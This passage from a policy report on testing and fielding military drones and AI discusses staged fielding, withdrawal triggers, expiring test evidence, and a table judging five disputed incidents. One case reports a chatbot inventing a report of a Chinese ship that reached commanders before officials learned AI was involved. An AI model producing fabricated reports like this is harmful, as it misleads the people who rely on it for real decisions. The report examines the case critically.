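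Clinical trials are a poor model for testing weapons in other ways. A drug stays the same between phases, while a drone's software may change every month. An enemy adapts faster than most diseases. One patient's bad reaction seldom causes another's, but 1,000 drones running the same model can all fail on the same day. Patients consent to a trial, whereas soldiers follow orders and nobody asks nearby civilians for their consent. A phase 3 trial can also take years, which is far too long for a unit under attack.

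Random assignment is practical when drones are scarce. If 40 platoons each want a drone and the ministry has only 20, it can draw lots to decide which platoons get one. All 20 drones are still issued, and comparing platoons with and without them is fairer than the comparison behind Anduril's claim about the Ghost X.

### Staged fielding and evidence that expires

In *staged fielding*, the ministry first permits limited use and widens it only as evidence comes in. In the guidebook's version, *task-based certification*, a system qualifies for one task at a time, as a human trainee does, and testers approve only the tasks where it has proved itself. The imagined reconnaissance drone might start with two platoons, by day, over farmland, in a sector that another drone already covers. Night and winter flying would each need separate trials.

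Each stage also needs a trigger for withdrawal. Suppose the ministry can accept a drone that loses its link on 2 per cent of sorties, but not one that loses it on 10 per cent, and reviews the results after every 50 sorties.

| Withdraw after | Chance of withdrawing the 2% drone | Chance of withdrawing the 10% drone |
|---|---|---|
| Three or more lost links | 8% | 89% |
| Four or more lost links | 2% | 75% |

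The better trigger for withdrawal depends on what the platoons would use instead. One irreversible failure, such as an attack on an ambulance, is enough. After a withdrawal, the platoons can keep the drone but return to older software or to the previous stage's limits. The trigger works only if platoons report their failures. In an emergency, they will also be tempted to ignore the limits. A platoon under attack at night will probably fly a drone that is limited to daytime use. Monitors should record such flights separately, because they are informative but don't show that the drone is ready for night use.

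Test evidence also goes out of date. Richard and colleagues describe the decision to field an AI agent as "a continuing act". They propose defining the conditions under which evidence expires and naming someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty. For the reconnaissance drone, results about the motors might last until the drone gets a new motor or the old one reaches a set number of hours. Results about recognition might last until the next retraining or the first snow, and results about jamming might last three months. When evidence expires, staff have to repeat the test or stop the use that depended on it.

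Not every change requires a full retest. The study suggests rules for working out which evidence an update affects, or plans that approve a limited range of changes in advance. American regulators already accept such plans for medical devices that contain AI. The study also suggests requiring new approval when a system's behaviour shifts without an update, which can happen as an agent's memory builds up.

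The Department of Defense's manual requires programme managers to write down what would trigger new operational tests after fielding. It lists new sensors, new data feeds and changing threats as reasons to measure performance again. However, the manual excludes generative AI because procedures for testing it operationally aren't yet mature, so it sets no triggers for the chatbots on GenAI.mil.

### The questions applied to five cases

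The table applies the nine questions to four of the disputed test results and to the false report about a Chinese ship. The boats are the ones that stopped during the Navy's exercise in May 2025. "Not public" means the answer isn't in published accounts, although officials may know it.

| Question | Navy boats | Altius crashes | Anvil fire | Army software memo | Chinese-ship report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
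| Did it stay contained and stop safely? | Boats idled, but crews had to tow them in overnight | No safe stop; both hit the ground in tests at Eglin | Burned 22 acres, inside the test site by Anduril's account | Yes, by Anduril's account: flaws in a testing environment | No: it reached commanders, and aircraft were in the air |
| Did anyone foresee it? | Not public | Not public | Not public | In general: security reviews look for such flaws | In general: chatbots were known to invent things |
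| Did engineers reproduce the fault? | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Did the fix survive retests? | Anduril reports a fix; retest results not public | Not public | Not public | Anduril reports a fix; retest results not public | Not public |
| Is the rate falling for the fielded version? | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Did conditions match intended use? | Partly: a Navy exercise at sea | Partly: release from a military plane | Not public | No: a testing environment | Yes: this was real use |
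| Did someone without a stake judge it? | Four sailors warned of danger; any formal finding not public | The Air Force wrote a summary; its verdict not public | Not public | Partly: the Army, which is the customer | Officials did, but only after the report had circulated |
| Did users know the limits? | Sailors said the company had misled the military | Not public | Not public | Not public | Apparently not: officials learned late that AI had helped |
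| Did anyone set stopping rules? | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| **Verdict** | Unresolved; the sailors' warning counts against that version | Unresolved; the missing explanation counts against that version | Too little known | Acceptable iteration so far | Unsafe fielding for this use |

The ship report is the clearest case because the mistake happened in real intelligence work rather than in a test. The verdict applies only to intelligence work, and the same chatbot might be acceptable for drafting travel orders.

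The Army memo is the most favorable of the five to the developer, because someone outside the company described the flaws and there is no sign that a unit was already relying on the software in combat. That assessment would change if the Army fielded a version that hadn't passed its own security review.

The evidence on the boats conflicts, and the sailors' warning should carry more weight than the company's assurance of a fix until someone publishes the retest results. The Altius crashes are a reason to hold back the version that crashed until engineers can explain them, but not to ground every Altius, since other models may not share the fault. The public record on the Anvil contains little beyond the size of the fire.

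Of the 45 answers in the table, 26 are "not public". Secrecy may explain many of them, but an official deciding whether to buy one of these systems can ask for the records. If programme staff still can't say whether engineers reproduced the fault, or how many failures would have stopped the tests, then probably nobody reproduced the fault or set a limit.
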